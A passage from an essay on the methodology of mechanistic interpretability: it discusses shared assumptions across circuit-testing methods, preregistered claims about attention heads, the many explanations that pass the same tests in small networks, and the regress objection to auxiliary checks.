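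The second dictionary could raise the score without making the test sounder. If it has a few very broad features that carry most of the model's information about the text, almost any circuit built from them will score well. She should therefore run random circuits of the same size in all four conditions. If they reach 80% too, the second dictionary has only made the test easier.

Adding a second set of prompts would double the number of conditions to eight. Crossing all six choices that Miller and colleagues list would take at least 64 conditions, which is feasible for a small model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a partly crossed design, in which the search method mattered much more than the replacement value.

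### When methods agree

If all eight scores are low, the circuit looks bad, but the tests may share a fault. To find a shared fault, the researcher needs evidence from a method that makes different assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also supported the role of the name mover heads with a calculation from the heads' own weights, which would still be evidence for that role if the ablation turned out to be faulty.

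Methods that share an assumption can agree and all be misleading. For example, the three search algorithms that missed edges in the compiled circuits all relied on values from other prompts. A researcher who wanted every edge the computation needs, but couldn't read the program, might have taken their agreement as good evidence that she had found them all.

Suppose a wrong circuit has a 20% chance of passing each of two tests. If the tests err independently, it has a 4% chance of passing both. But suppose three quarters of those false passes come from an assumption that both tests share, and that misleads both whenever it is false. The chance of passing both is then:

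0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

Here 0.15 is the chance that the shared assumption makes both tests err, and 0.059 is the chance that a given test errs when the assumption causes no error. Adding the second test reduces the risk of error only from 20% to about 15%.

Researchers can estimate how much two methods' errors overlap by running both on networks with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench, and counting how often they make the same mistake. That is more informative than comparing the methods' average accuracy.

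### Registering claims in advance

Researchers with a sound method can still fool themselves by choosing the threshold or the attention heads after seeing the scores. He et al. tried to prevent this by writing down their claims before the final test.

He and colleagues use pairs of prompts with different right answers. For indirect objects, the two prompts differ only in which name they repeat. The researchers copy the outputs of a set of heads at the last word from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the right answer for the prompt the outputs came from. A typical claim is that the intervention succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs for some set of at most three heads.

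How many trials does it take to establish such a claim? The answer depends on its information distance, which measures how much evidence an average trial gives against the closest possible mechanism that would make the claim false. If the best set's true success rate is *p* and the threshold is *t*, the distance is:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*))

To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below *α*, a researcher needs at least ln(1/*α*)/*D* trials on average. With the threshold *t* at 0.9 and *α* at 0.05, a success rate of 95% gives a distance *D* of 0.0167 and a minimum of about 180 trials. A success rate of 91% is a fifth as far above the threshold, which gives a distance of 0.00057 and a minimum of about 5,200 trials, nearly 30 times as many.

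No number of trials can establish a claim if some mechanism that would make it false predicts the same results in every experiment the researcher can run. For example, researchers built two small networks, one with feedback connections and the other a simple chain, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a fixed delay. Nobody can tell the two apart from inputs and outputs at that delay, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Researchers can partly work out beforehand whether the experiments available to them could separate two hypotheses.

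He and colleagues applied their method to seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. They searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered the claims, the candidate sets and the number of trials they expected to need before running the tests on newly drawn prompts.

They registered 224 claims and tested 223, because the last would have taken too many trials. They certified 220, meaning the evidence for each reached a level that a false claim would have at most a 5% chance of reaching. For 89% of those, the number of trials fell within the predicted range, which they had expected to be right 80% of the time. The three claims they did not certify all had a threshold of 98% and involved sets of heads that succeeded on about 98.0% to 98.1% of trials, which was too close to the threshold to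 settle them.

The procedure protects against the common mistake of testing many sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and reporting the best, which may have scored well by luck. In He and colleagues' simulations on GPT-2 models, this practice accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. Their own procedure accepted none in 3,600 tests of false claims.

He and colleagues registered a claim only if a set of heads had already passed the threshold in the pilot, so 220 out of 223 is not an estimate of how often circuit claims are true. The result does show that the pilots were reliable and that the successes weren't due to chance or hindsight.

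It also leaves several assumptions untested, because the prompt templates and the type of intervention stayed fixed, and the sets contained only attention heads at the last word. These choices matter a lot. In GPT-2 small, three S-inhibition heads are enough to pass the 90% threshold, but Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. The two results don't conflict, because He and colleagues changed three heads while the rest of the model worked normally, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit and tested whether those inside could still do the task.

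A certificate also depends only on how often an intervention succeeds. He and colleagues consider this an advantage because the same procedure could be applied to directions found by gradient descent or to sparse autoencoder features. But a direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use could also be certified, if interventions on it succeeded often enough. Registering the claim beforehand would not reveal that the pathway is normally unused.

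Precise results can hide a bad assumption. He and colleagues compared ways of recording small simulated networks when the analysis was wrong about one unit. Recording three of the four units after two steps gave estimates about six times as precise as recording them after one step, but it detected the mistake 12% of the time instead of 95%. Recording all four units after one step matched the higher precision and detected the mistake 85% of the time. Recording more of the network can therefore give a precise answer without making the assumptions much harder to check.

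### Many explanations that pass

Even if every auxiliary assumption is true, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a network small enough to try every circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

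The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

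These counts exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are. Two circuits that differ by one idle connection count as two, and the 75 Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had different edges but appeared to do the same thing. The matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss as duplicates, because "either input but not both" and "one without the other, or the reverse" have different intermediate steps.

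The problem may come partly from the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise used in training, so few swaps could tell two algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks on more tasks at once, up to four, which fits this idea. They don't claim their counts carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

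A stricter criterion can reduce the number of candidates. He and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models from different random starts and found that, in each, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed their 90% threshold. But the threshold is partly arbitrary, and the original GPT-2 small needs three heads at 90% and apparently four at 95%. Knowing which heads are enough to change the answer also doesn't show which algorithm they carry out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in Méloux and colleagues' networks.

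Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control what a network does. Uniqueness matters more to a researcher who wants to know how the network works. She can check her auxiliary assumptions to learn whether a failed prediction counts against her circuit, but passing a test doesn't rule out rival explanations that would also have passed.

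### The regress objection

A sceptic could object that these checks also depend on assumptions. The researcher can test her ablation on networks with known circuits, but to trust that test she must assume that those networks resemble hers. Checking this takes another experiment with further assumptions.

The objection isn't decisive, because some checks are less doubtful than the assumptions they support. The test that He and colleagues ran on their code relies on little more than the structure of a transformer. Li and Janson's proof about the best constant holds whichever circuit the model uses. Other checks are less secure, but they don't all rely on the same assumptions. If an ablation gives the right answer in compiled networks and also agrees with a calculation from the trained model's weights, a sceptic needs two unrelated faults to explain why both results are misleading.

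The objection is stronger when a check relies on the assumption it is supposed to test. This happens if a researcher uses InterpBench to check whether values from another prompt are good replacements. Its circuits are considered known because swapping activations between inputs has the right effect, and that swap is the same kind of ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the unpaired parts of these networks can also supply a constant that the output needs. Zero ablation would remove that constant, and the benchmark would then count a method as wrong for including parts that the network needs. Compiled networks are better for this purpose because their circuits come from a readable program.

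The four assumptions behind the bracket test differ in how far the researcher can check them without relying on her circuit:

| Assumption | A check that doesn't use the circuit | What that check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the dictionary captures what matters | Train dictionaries on artificial data with known features | The model's features resemble the artificial ones |
| A2: nothing relevant lies in the error | Swap only the error between round-bracket and square-bracket prompts | The mixed activation doesn't itself mislead the model |
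| A3: the prompts engage the mechanism | Test the model on newly written sentences | Memorised text is the main alternative to the mechanism |
| A4: the ablation removes only what it should | Test correct circuits in compiled networks | Trained networks respond to ablation in a similar way |

A3 is the hardest assumption to test separately from the claim. New sentences can rule out memorised text, but the model might close brackets in some of them by another route. The researcher can tell whether a sentence engages her mechanism only if she can recognise the mechanism at work, and her main description of it is the circuit she is testing.
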